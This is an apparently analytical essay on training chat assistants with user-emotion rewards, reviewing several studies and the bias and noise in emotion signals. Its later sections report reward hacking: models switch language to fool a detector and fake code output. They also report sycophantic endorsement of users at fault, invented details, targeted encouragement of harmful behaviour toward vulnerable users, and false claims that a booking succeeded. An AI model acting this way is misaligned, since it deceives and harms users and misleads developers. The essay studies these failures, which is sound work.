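| Compare labels with those of fluent readers (Dorn and colleagues) | What fluent readers perceive | Whether the writer felt it |
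| Compare faces with the same movements (Chen and Joo) | Measured expression | Anything the software mismeasured |
| Change only the stated group (Herbert and colleagues) | Everything else in the description | Errors caused by dialect, style or voice |

Combining self-reports with labels from fluent readers would separate the explanations best. Suppose two groups report the same amount of anger, but a recogniser misses more of it in one group. If readers from that group can identify the anger in the same messages, the recogniser missed anger that the text expressed. If they can't, the writers probably didn't put the anger into words. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* collected both kinds of label for social media posts but mainly compared kinds of reader, not groups of writers.

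## Experiments that train assistants on emotion signals

Random errors in emotion labels can average out in training, so the direct test of a signal is to train a model on it and ask people whether the model has improved. Researchers first did this with small chatbots and live users. Some later projects use simulated users, which are cheaper and always available.

### Sentiment and laughter in live chats

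In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They scored the bots' replies partly by what the user typed next. They measured sentiment with DeepMoji, a program trained to predict the emojis in tweets, and gave a high score to messages for which it predicted happy emojis. They measured laughter by counting how often the user typed "ha".

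The reward was a weighted sum of seven scores (weights rounded):

R = 0.14 × sentiment + 0.14 × sentiment transition + 0.15 × laughter + 0.15 × words typed by the user + 0.12 × conversation length + 0.14 × similarity to the user's message + 0.16 × questions asked by the bot

Sentiment transition is higher when the user's most positive moment comes after their most negative one. The three emotional terms together make up 44% of the weight.

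Bots trained only to increase this reward fell apart. They asked a question in every turn and made every reply as long as possible, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" Jaques and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, and maximised

E[R] / c − KL(trained model ‖ original model)

where E[R] is the average reward, KL measures how far the two models' word probabilities differ, and c is a constant that sets the balance. Developers still commonly use a penalty like this when they train language models on human feedback. With it, the bots wrote more realistic sentences and became more polite, supportive and cheerful.

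Ninety crowd workers then chatted with the bots and rated them out of 7. Among bots trained on a single signal, the one trained on users' sentiment got the highest quality rating, at 2.47. The one trained on users' explicit votes got 2.14. The researchers concluded that sentiment is the more practical signal because people rarely vote. But each rating had a margin of error of more than 0.3, so the difference may be due to chance. The trained bots also drew more positive reactions than the language model they started from, but their quality ratings were no better.

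Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the experiment with about three times as much data and 80 new raters. They considered 30 possible signals and kept those that were higher for replies users had upvoted. They also deleted messages containing profanity so the bots wouldn't learn bad behaviour from users. This probably also removed some of the clearest signs of anger.

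Reactions and ratings now diverged much more clearly. On a standardised scale of users' positive reactions, the original language model scored −0.04 and the two main trained bots scored 0.10 and 0.25. But the trained bots' quality ratings were lower, at 2.23 and 1.98, compared with 2.65 for the original model. Jaques and colleagues blame repetition, since the trained bots had settled on a narrow range of lines that had worked before. With so little data, almost any reward could lead to such repetition.

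Repetition may not be the whole explanation, though. The researchers also trained eight bots on one signal each, including one on the positive sentiment of its own words. That bot drew the most positive reactions of the eight but got the lowest quality rating, 1.90. People tend to respond warmly to kindness, even when the conversation is poor. In one example from the paper, a bot wished the user a great day and the user replied that this was "very sweet".

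These bots had fewer than 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and even the best of them were bad at conversation, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about current assistants. But the experiments used judgments from the people who had the conversations, and several later ones did not.

### Facial reactions to a simulated taxi

A developer can also learn from people's faces without naming an emotion. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach it.

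Software measured the viewers' facial movements and head motion, and a neural network learned to predict from these which of the three events had occurred. Because the researchers already knew the value of each event, they didn't have to assume that a smile means success, and the network could learn whatever movements went with each event. This avoids most of the problems with emotion labels, because the method doesn't use what the viewers felt.

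The main test was to rank the three events from best to worst using only a viewer's reactions. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Getting two of the three pairs of events in the right order gives a tau of 0.33. Six of the researchers tried the task with the events disguised and averaged 0.21. Only one, who scored 0.57, clearly beat chance. The network also did significantly better than chance on recordings it hadn't seen.

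The network then guided a taxi live, using the faces of ten new viewers. For nine of the ten, the taxi earned more than random driving would have. Cui and colleagues also applied a network trained on the taxi task to recordings of people watching a robot sort rubbish. Averaged over the viewers, its scores ranked eight of the robot's performances with a tau of 0.70. A single face is weak evidence, and averaging helps when many people react to the same event, but in an ordinary chat only one person sees each reply, so there are no other reactions to average.

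The setting was also unusually favourable. The viewers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at, and each event immediately affected their pay. Someone using an assistant may be looking at a colleague, and may not notice a wrong formula until the next day.

### Faces combined with a rating

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used listeners' faces to help identify which remarks made a conversation good or bad, since a single rating at the end doesn't show this. Their method, GELI, combines "global explicit" feedback (the rating) with "local implicit" feedback (the listener's face after each remark).

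Their data came from 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes each. Afterwards, participants reported how positive or negative they had felt overall. A face classifier trained on *AffectNet* labelled the listener's expression throughout. The face signal for a remark was 1 if the label was happiness and 0 for any other label, including neutral and surprise.

Lee and colleagues then trained a reward model, which is a program that predicts a reward for each remark. It had two aims. The rewards for all the remarks in a conversation should add up to the participant's rating, and the reward for each remark should match the face signal. In symbols, with R for the rating, rₜ for the reward of remark t and fₜ for the face signal, training minimised

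λ (R − Σ rₜ)² + (1 − λ) × average of (fₜ − rₜ)²

where λ sets how much weight the rating gets.

Suppose a conversation has 160 remarks and a rating of 80. A reward of 0.5 for every remark satisfies the first aim but is useless for training, because good and bad remarks get the same reward. If the listener smiled after 80 of the remarks, giving those a reward of 1 and the others 0 satisfies both aims. The reward model takes only the text as input, so after training it can score a chatbot's replies without a camera.

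The researchers used this reward model to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They also trained versions on the ratings alone and on the faces alone. Then 300 crowd workers read conversation excerpts, each followed by several possible replies, and ticked the ones that met each of eight criteria. The table gives some of the results, including those from a second test on conversations written by GPT-3.5.

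| Source of the reply | Would make the user feel positive | Would talk to it again | Makes sense | Would talk to it again (second test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the original conversation | 16% | 17% | 85% | not tested |
| Llama 2 before training | 27% | 28% | 80% | 66% |
| Trained on ratings alone | 16% | 11% | 69% | 30% |
| Trained on faces alone | 25% | 26% | 90% | 51% |
| Trained on both | 44% | 42% | 81% | 70% |

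The model trained on the combined reward beat the untrained model on all eight criteria in the first test, though barely on making sense, and on seven in the second. Training on the face signal alone made the model worse on five criteria in the first test and on all eight in the second. These results support using faces to spread a person's own rating over a conversation, but count against using faces as the reward.

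Lee and colleagues suggest that the two signals help together, though each hurts alone, because neither contains enough information by itself. The reward model trained on ratings alone gave nearly the same score to every remark, as in the example above. Using faces alone rewards anything that precedes a smile, regardless of how the conversation turned out. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers trained each version only once, and the margins they report come from repeating the evaluation. Because training runs vary, chance could account for part of the differences.

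The crowd workers are also a questionable standard. They seldom ticked the replies that people had really given, even though most participants had enjoyed the conversations (77% of ratings were at least 70 out of 100). Real speech looks bad in a transcript. One human reply begins "Uh huh. Yeah. Uh huh. Yeah.", which can be pleasant to hear from an attentive listener. If the workers undervalue replies that people enjoyed in conversation, they may overvalue others. Nobody in this experiment talked to the trained chatbot and then reported how the conversation felt.

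Conversations between people are an odd source of training data for an assistant. Participants could see each other, and if expressions are messages, as Fridlund argues, much of their smiling was meant for the other person. Only about 2% of the ratings were below 50, so the reward model had very few bad conversations to learn from, though an assistant's developer mostly wants to know about failures.

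### A simulated user with a mood

*RLVER*, from a team at Tencent, replaces people during training with a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, which plays the user. DeepSeek-V3 receives a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. After each reply from the model in training, the simulated user estimates how the character would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the character's next message. The conversation stops when the character reaches its emotional goal, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

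The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 scenarios such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. Its score on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of emotional support, rose from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models available, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's math score hardly changed, going from 77.8 to 76.6, and its coding improved slightly.

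The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Without this step, the same training algorithm reached only 61.7. A different algorithm reached 68.3 without the reasoning and 72.0 with it, so the large gain doesn't depend on one set-up.

But the benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, played by default by the same DeepSeek-V3 model. Any habit that DeepSeek-V3 scores too highly would raise scores in both training and the benchmark. The model also improved much less on everyday small talk, again with simulated users, rising from 37.8 to 62.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3. Some of what the model learned was evidently specific to comforting people in trouble.

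*RLVER* argues that the model didn't exploit the reward, partly because its replies didn't simply get longer. That rules out one way of exploiting it, but praise also became much more frequent during training, and its effect on the simulated users' mood went from negative to strongly positive. Encouragement and flattery, if well judged, could both produce this pattern, and the emotion score doesn't distinguish between them.

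### What "verifiable" means

*RLVER* stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. "Verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer against something outside the model. If the correct answer is 42 and the model writes 41, the reward is zero, regardless of how anyone judges the reasoning.

An emotion score has no such answer key. *RLVER* calls its scores verifiable because the simulated user derives each change through explicit steps from the persona, the goal and the conversation so far. Someone can read those steps and see why the score fell from 60 to 45. The method is also meant to give consistent scores for the same conversation. These properties are useful, especially for finding bugs, but they don't show that a person in that situation would have felt worse.

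The score is in effect an observer label for a simulated person. If the simulated user takes the viewpoint of an average observer, as GPT-4 did in Tak and Gratch's experiment, a model trained on the score learns to respond in ways that observers would expect to please people.

### Rewarding the better of several reactions

A raw emotion score blames the assistant for bad news. If the hotel a customer wants is full, every honest reply will disappoint. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, deal with this by comparing replies at the same point in the conversation. Their system, LUSTER, helps people find information and make bookings. During training it writes several alternative replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion. A positive emotion counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward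 for each reply is

r = (m − mean of m) / standard deviation of m

where m is the value of the reaction to that reply.

Suppose the hotel is full and four replies draw reactions of −1, −1, 0 and 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the rewards are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The assistant earns a high reward for leaving the customer merely neutral, which seems right. If all four replies disappoint the customer equally, the system discards the comparison.

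Comparing replies removes the effect of a bad situation, but it still favours whichever reply the user likes best, even if that reply is false. Suppose three replies say that the hotel is full, which is true, and the fourth falsely claims to have booked a room. If the reactions score −1, −1, −1 and +1, each truthful reply gets a reward of −0.58 and the false one gets +1.73.

LUSTER therefore adds a second reward for completing the task. The total reward is ρA + r, where r is the first reward, A estimates how much a reply improves the eventual outcome, and ρ sets the weight of A. Feng and colleagues tested the parts separately, using 3,000 simulated conversations per version. They first trained every version to imitate human operators.

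| Training | Tasks completed | Simulated users' average sentiment (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without emotion labels | 54.4% | 0.327 |
| Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 |
| The same, plus the emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 |
| The same, plus the task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| The same, plus both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 |

The emotion reward alone produced the happiest simulated users but the fewest completed tasks. It also increased the rate at which replies left out or invented details, from 1.50% to 2.19%. Feng and colleagues conclude that a reply can please the simulated user while containing false or incomplete information. When they repeated the experiment with a different base model, the emotion reward alone raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%, so the drop in completed tasks isn't inevitable, but errors increased with that model too.

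Crowd workers also used the system to pursue assigned goals, then rated their own mood from 1 to 5. The version with both rewards averaged 4.22 and the version without emotion labels or reinforcement learning averaged 4.05, a difference that the researchers don't report as significant. Even a clear difference would not have shown that the emotion reward worked, since the task reward could have produced it. The share of conversations with clarifying questions rose from 53% to 73%, and the share with a warm closing rose from 10% to 22%. Clarifying questions probably helped people get what they wanted, but a warm closing may improve someone's mood without helping them in that way.

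### Several judges instead of one

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, argue that a reward based only on the user's reaction, or only on how warm the reply sounds, teaches half of empathy. Their model first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores the analysis for understanding and the reply for expression, and also estimates how the user would receive it. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, the three scores are combined with a harmonic mean:

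r_emp = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

A single low score lowers a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.42. A warm reply that misunderstands the problem therefore can't get a high reward.

A fourth score, from the viewpoint of a bystander, covers clarity, accuracy and the absence of flattery. It enters as a penalty, so that the full reward is

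r = r_emp + 0.5 × (bystander score − 1)

This safeguard is useful but limited, because the penalty can never exceed 0.5. A soothing reply with perfect empathy scores and a bystander score of zero would earn 0.5, while an accurate but cool reply with an empathy score of 0.4 and a perfect bystander score would earn only 0.4. Whether such extreme cases arise depends on how independently GPT-4o-mini scores the four qualities.

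In *PERM*, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that *RLVER* had used. Its score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence graded by language models, rose from 60.1 to 66.6, while the released *RLVER* model scored 61.8. Training with a general-purpose reward model produced a score of 62.3. *PERM* also reports a blinded study in which about 70% of users preferred its model's replies. This is better evidence than scores from a language model, but it doesn't show that users felt better after reading the replies.

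### Checking simulated users against people

Researchers usually validate a simulated user by comparing its scores with another measure. *RLVER* relies on earlier work on its simulator, which found that the scores correlated strongly with ratings of empathy and with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychological questionnaire about relationships. The correlation with the questionnaire is good evidence for the score if the people who had the conversations answered it, but if a language model did, it mainly shows that language models agree with one another.

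Strong chatbots tend to score higher than weak ones on almost any measure of conversation, so two measures can correlate closely across chatbots and still rank two replies from the same chatbot differently. Training uses the reward to compare replies from the same chatbot thousands of times.

The simulated user's temperament also makes a large difference. *RLVER* describes a more demanding version that kept more of its feelings and needs to itself and accepted the model's approach 33% of the time instead of 52%. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with this version. Training with the demanding version didn't help. The resulting model scored 44.7 in the harder test, and a model trained without written reasoning scored 25.9. *RLVER* attributes this to a reserved user giving the model too little feedback to learn from.

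Real users may be closer to the reserved kind. Feng and colleagues noticed that the people in their study wrote much shorter requests than the simulated user did, because they wanted to finish the task. The user who replied "SHORTER" to ChatGPT would be hard to simulate with a model that generates an explanation of the user's feelings at every turn.

The study by Feng and colleagues also allows a direct comparison of people and simulated users, because both tried three of the same systems. One was EmoLoop, an older system that also used an emotion reward.

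| System | Simulated users' average sentiment (−1 to 1) | Real users' mood afterwards (1 to 5) | Tasks completed with simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop | 0.380 | 3.86 | 37.2% |
| LUSTER without emotion labels or reinforcement learning | 0.327 | 4.05 | 54.4% |
| LUSTER with both rewards | 0.352 | 4.22 | 58.0% |

The simulated users were happiest with EmoLoop, which left real users in the worst mood of the three systems. Real users' moods differed significantly between EmoLoop and the full version of LUSTER. The comparison between simulated and real users is limited because one measure averages mood over a conversation, the other records it at the end, and three systems are too few to estimate a correlation. But real users' moods followed the same order as task completion, so the simulated users may have given too much weight to how the system spoke and too little to whether it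 got the booking right.

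## What an assistant learns from flawed emotion signals

Whether an assistant learns from an error in its reward, such as the simulated users' misplaced liking for EmoLoop, depends on how the error relates to the assistant's replies.

### Random and systematic errors

The reward for a reply can be written as

R = V + b + ε

where V is how good the reply really is for the user. The systematic error, b, is the average amount by which the score is too high or too low for replies of that kind. The random error, ε, varies from case to case and averages zero.

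Suppose an assistant ends half of its replies with a warm closing line that makes them no better but raises their emotion scores by 0.05 on average, and that random errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. If training compares n replies that have the line with n that don't, their average scores will differ by 0.05, give or take about 0.3 × √(2/n). With 50 replies of each kind, this random error is about 0.06, which is enough to hide the line's effect. With 5,000 of each kind, it is 0.006, and the effect is clear. More data therefore reduces the damage from random errors but makes the assistant more certain to learn the scores' systematic error in favor of the closing line.

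A systematic error that is the same for every reply does no harm, because it doesn't change which reply scores best.

A recogniser usually gives the same message the same score every time, so its errors repeat rather than vary at random. They behave like random errors only if they are unrelated to what the assistant wrote.

### What happens with automatic graders

The best evidence on how these errors affect training comes from mathematics and programming tasks, where researchers can check whether an answer is correct. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and its automatic graders also make mistakes.

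Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random grading errors should do. Their central quantity is

J = (share of good answers that the grader accepts) − (share of bad answers that it accepts)

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that ignores the answer has a J of 0. If J is positive, the model should eventually get as good as it would with a perfect grader, but more slowly. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is negative, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code with artificial grading errors, and as predicted, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

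Systematic errors can have very different results. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. With a correct grader, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors in the grading delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy. They then changed the grader to also accept any answer containing a particular word.

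When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start its answers with "Certainly!" and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Its accuracy rose for a while and then stalled, because once every answer earned the maximum score, the model had nothing left to learn from. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

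The outcome depended on whether the rewarded habit went with good or bad answers before training. Egashira and colleagues measured this by comparing the quality of answers that already contained a given phrase with that of the model's other answers to the same question. Rewarding a common phrase that went with good answers tended to produce a plateau, while rewarding a common phrase that went with bad answers produced a collapse. Rare phrases that went with bad answers mostly disappeared during training and did little damage.

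A warm closing line is probably like "Certainly", since it can follow a good answer as easily as a bad one. Telling users they are right when they are wrong is more like "python", because the assistant can't do that and also give a good answer.

A grader's average error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one version, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept only those on one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up worse. An average also doesn't show where the errors occur. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) describes a grader that accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. Xin didn't train any models, but a model trained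 with that grader wouldn't be penalized for off-by-one errors on large numbers.

Graders that rejected good answers usually harmed accuracy less than graders that accepted bad ones, but they could still change behaviour in strange ways. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. A recogniser that detects satisfaction only when users state it might similarly teach an assistant to keep asking "Did that help?"

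*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the claim that random errors are nearly harmless. It found that training data used in earlier research, which was supposed to be all wrong, contained correct answers. Models trained on answers that really were wrong did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on clean data. In a database-query task, accuracy was 5–12% lower when the training data contained real human mistakes.

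I think the two sides are partly talking about different things. If the answer key for a question is wrong, the grader will reject every correct answer to that question, so the error doesn't average out over repeated attempts as Rad and colleagues assume. Mistakes in emotion labels can persist in the same way, because a recogniser that has learned to label "thanks" as happiness will do so every time.

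A developer also can't rely on the reward to reveal the problem. Suppose that during training the share of replies with a high emotion score rises from 50% to 70%, while the share of high-scoring replies that are bad rises from 20% to 50%. The share of all replies that are both good and high-scoring then falls from 40% to 35%, even though the reward has gone up. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which this happens and prove that the training record alone can't, in general, show which accepted answers are wrong. Their proof assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer, which favors the grader. An emotion log has the same limitation, because it contains the same "happy, 0.8" for a user whose formula works and for one who wrongly thinks it does.

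### When one group's anger is misread more often

Errors can also be systematic for some users and not others. In the audit by Dorn and colleagues, the recogniser SpanEmo falsely detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Suppose a developer gives a reply a reward of 0 if the recogniser detects anger in the user's next message, and 1 otherwise. For simplicity, suppose also that bad replies always make users angry, good replies never do, and the recogniser detects 80% of real anger in both groups.

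| | Users who write general American English | Users who write AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a good reply | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Average reward for a bad reply | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gap between good and bad | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The gap is the reward's J. It is positive for both groups, so both groups' reactions point in the right direction, but the signal from AAVE users is much weaker. The 80% detection rate for real anger is an assumption. If the recogniser instead caught 91% in both groups, which is SpanEmo's overall rate in the audit, the gap would be 0.31 for AAVE users and 0.66 for the other group.

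Filtering out conversations with detected anger would remove many of the AAVE users' conversations. If half of the replies are good, the filter keeps 47.5% of the first group's conversations and 30% of the AAVE users'. The AAVE conversations it keeps are also less likely to contain a good reply, at 67% compared with 79% for the first group.

LUSTER subtracts the average reward of several replies to the same user, which removes any constant offset. In the example, the average is 0.475 for the first group and 0.30 for the second, and subtracting it means the assistant is no longer penalised just for talking to someone who writes AAVE. But subtracting the same number from the rewards for a good reply and a bad one doesn't change the gap between them, which is still 0.55 for one group and 0.20 for the other.

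Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as LUSTER also does, hardly helps. Rad and colleagues show that the gap then becomes J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. When half the replies are good, σ is about 0.50 for the first group and 0.46 for the second, so the gaps become 1.10 and 0.44. The standard deviations are similar because either differences in reply quality or the recogniser's mistakes can make a yes-or-no score vary a lot.

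At the rates in the table, an assistant needs almost nine times as many reactions from AAVE users as from the other group to tell a good reply from a bad one with the same confidence. If training could go on indefinitely and the errors were random, the assistant might learn to serve both groups equally well. But developers stop training at some point, and the assistant is likely to serve AAVE users less well when they do.

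The groups also share one assistant. Suppose AAVE users prefer long answers, other users prefer short ones, and the assistant can't tell which group a user belongs to. Each of the other users then has 2.75 times as much influence on training as each AAVE user, so training would favor short answers even if AAVE users outnumbered the others two to one.

These errors may not be random within a group, since profanity and particular expressions seem to cause some of the false anger labels. An assistant could then increase its reward by getting people to write differently, perhaps by using a stiff tone that discourages casual language. This effect and the weaker learning for AAVE users are only plausible guesses, because nobody has trained an assistant on these labels and compared the results for the two groups.

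### A correctly read emotion can be the wrong target

Better recognisers could fix the problem in the previous example, but they can't fix every systematic error. Let F be how pleased the user really is and L the average score that the recogniser gives to that user's reaction, both on the same scale as V. The systematic error then has two parts:

b = (L − F) + (F − V)

An emotion label used to score an answer can be wrong in two ways. The label may not match what the user feels, and the feeling may not match the value of the answer. A perfect recogniser would remove only the first error.

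Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. On scales from 0 to 1, an honest reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for how the user feels afterwards, while flattery scores 0.1 and 0.8. A perfect emotion recogniser would give flattery 0.5 more reward than honesty. A poor one that passes on only a fifth of the difference in feeling would give it 0.1 more. When pleasing users conflicts with helping them, a more accurate recogniser therefore trains the wrong behaviour faster.

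*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of failure to compression. A developer wants several things, such as truth, safety and a suitable tone, but training uses a single number, so very different replies can get the same score. A user can be pleased because the answer solved the problem, was kind or agreed with them, and one emotion score can't distinguish these reasons.

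### Users who privately want to hear that they are right

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the wrong-target problem most directly. Its experiments use the training method from *RLVER*, which rewards the model based on simulated users' emotion scores. In the original set of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the model in training isn't given this goal.

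Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each time, varying only the share of these validation-seekers (0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%). They trained the model once at 12% and three times at each of the other shares. A newer Qwen model played the users.

They then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault and the other half not at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster that they weren't in the wrong and didn't point out any fault of theirs. Two language models from different families labelled the replies without being shown which model had written them. Warm replies that also pointed out a fault rarely counted as endorsements, so the measure doesn't only measure warmth.

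Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure at 34–36%. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, the figure rose by an average of 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other.

Asking for honesty made almost no difference. In one version of the test, posters added a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with this request and 13 points without it. The request had barely affected the untrained model either.

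Individual runs varied a lot. In the four runs the researchers originally planned to use for this test, endorsement after a request for honesty rose by 13 and 6 points in the two runs with 24.6% validation-seekers, and by 11 and 21 points in the two with 50%. The figure of 3 to 4 points is therefore an average trend, and a developer who trained a single model could see a much larger or smaller change.

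The likely cause is that the model couldn't tell who wanted validation. A classifier scored only 63% at identifying the user's goal from the opening message, where guessing would score 50%. The model could still earn reward from users who wanted validation by endorsing everyone a little more readily. In the training conversations, its endorsement of simulated users who wanted to reflect on or analyse a situation rose from 71% to 92%. The model also rarely challenged users in the alternative replies it generated, so there were few challenges for training to reward.

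### Discrimination and criterion

A model that endorses more people who are at fault may have become worse at recognising fault, or it may recognise fault as well as before but endorse people more readily. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between these possibilities.

In a smoke alarm, for example, discrimination is how differently the alarm responds to a fire and to burnt toast, which depends on the quality of the sensor. The criterion is how strong the signal must be before the alarm sounds. With a lower criterion, the alarm detects more fires but also goes off more often for burnt toast.

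For the Reddit posts, let H be the share of posters not at fault whom the model endorses, and F the share of posters at fault whom it endorses. Discrimination, written d′, and the criterion, c, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the model treats the two groups more differently. A lower c means that it endorses everyone more readily.

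Before training, the model endorsed 61% of posters not at fault and 34% of those at fault, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. According to the same judge, increasing the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered c by 0.46 on average and raised d′ by 0.12. If the original model changed by these amounts, it would endorse about 79% of posters not at fault and 50% of those at fault.

The trained model still distinguished between the two groups at least as well as before, but it endorsed people in both more readily. Some of the extra endorsements were deserved, since they went to people who had done nothing wrong. Teaching such a model more about fault probably won't help much, because the problem is how readily it endorses people.

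Telling the model each user's goal during training changed which posters it endorsed without making its endorsements more accurate. The model endorsed at least 96% of posters who stated a validation-seeking goal, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did. Among people who asked for honesty, endorsement of those at fault rose by only 3 to 4 points. Few real users would state such a goal, so this isn't a ready solution.

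### The same effect without emotion scores

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation from 1 to 10. The language model that gave the rating had no access to the user's private goal or emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Models trained with 50% validation-seekers still endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty more than models trained with none did. According to one judge, the difference was 13 points with the general rating and 17 with emotion scores. According to the other, it was 18 and 21 points.

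At least three-quarters of the effect therefore remained after the emotion score was removed. The rating model could read the user's replies, and its ratings correlated 0.76 with the emotion scores, so it probably gave higher ratings to conversations where the user sounded pleased. A thumbs-up button or a satisfaction survey could also produce this problem if the users giving the feedback want validation.

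The mix of users matters more here than the type of score. When no simulated user wanted validation, neither reward noticeably raised endorsement in the Qwen model, so rewarding users' emotions doesn't always make a model more agreeable. But developers who collect feedback from real users can't exclude everyone who wants validation, and they usually don't know what share of their users want it.

The experiments have important limits. All the users in training were simulated, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly the simulator rewards agreement. The tests covered single replies about personal conflicts, not medical questions or computer code. Reddit's verdicts are the opinions of strangers who have read one side of the story. The model that played the users was also one of the two main judges, although the other judge and two human annotators provided independent checks. For replies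 to requests for honesty, a third, more lenient judge found a rise of only 1.1 points for each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers.

A Llama model trained with 50% validation-seekers also endorsed at-fault posters more, by 18 to 22 points when they asked for honesty. But endorsement also rose by 6 points in one of the Llama runs without any validation-seekers, so the mix of users doesn't explain all of the Llama increase. Five of six publicly released models trained for empathy also endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty more than their original versions did. These models differ from their originals in several ways. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one did.

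Models trained for empathy may not be better at tracking what users feel. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with RLVER improved manipulative simulated users' emotion scores more than the untrained model did (0.963 compared with 0.761) but was not measurably better at tracking their emotional states.

### Users who are easy to please in harmful ways

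An assistant can also learn to treat vulnerable users differently from other users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In some conversations, users told the assistant about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the assistant highly for encouraging them to give in.

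At first, every simulated user gave this kind of feedback, and within a few rounds of training the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour. The researchers then limited such feedback to a small group of users whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. Even when this group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice.

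The assistants had different information, which can explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Williams and colleagues gave their assistant clues about which users would reward bad behaviour, so it could target them. Without those clues, an assistant has to change how it treats everyone. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations would have more of these clues, so targeting may be the more likely outcome.

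In another set of conversations, the assistant tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. A reward based only on emotion would encourage the same kind of lie, as in the full hotel example.

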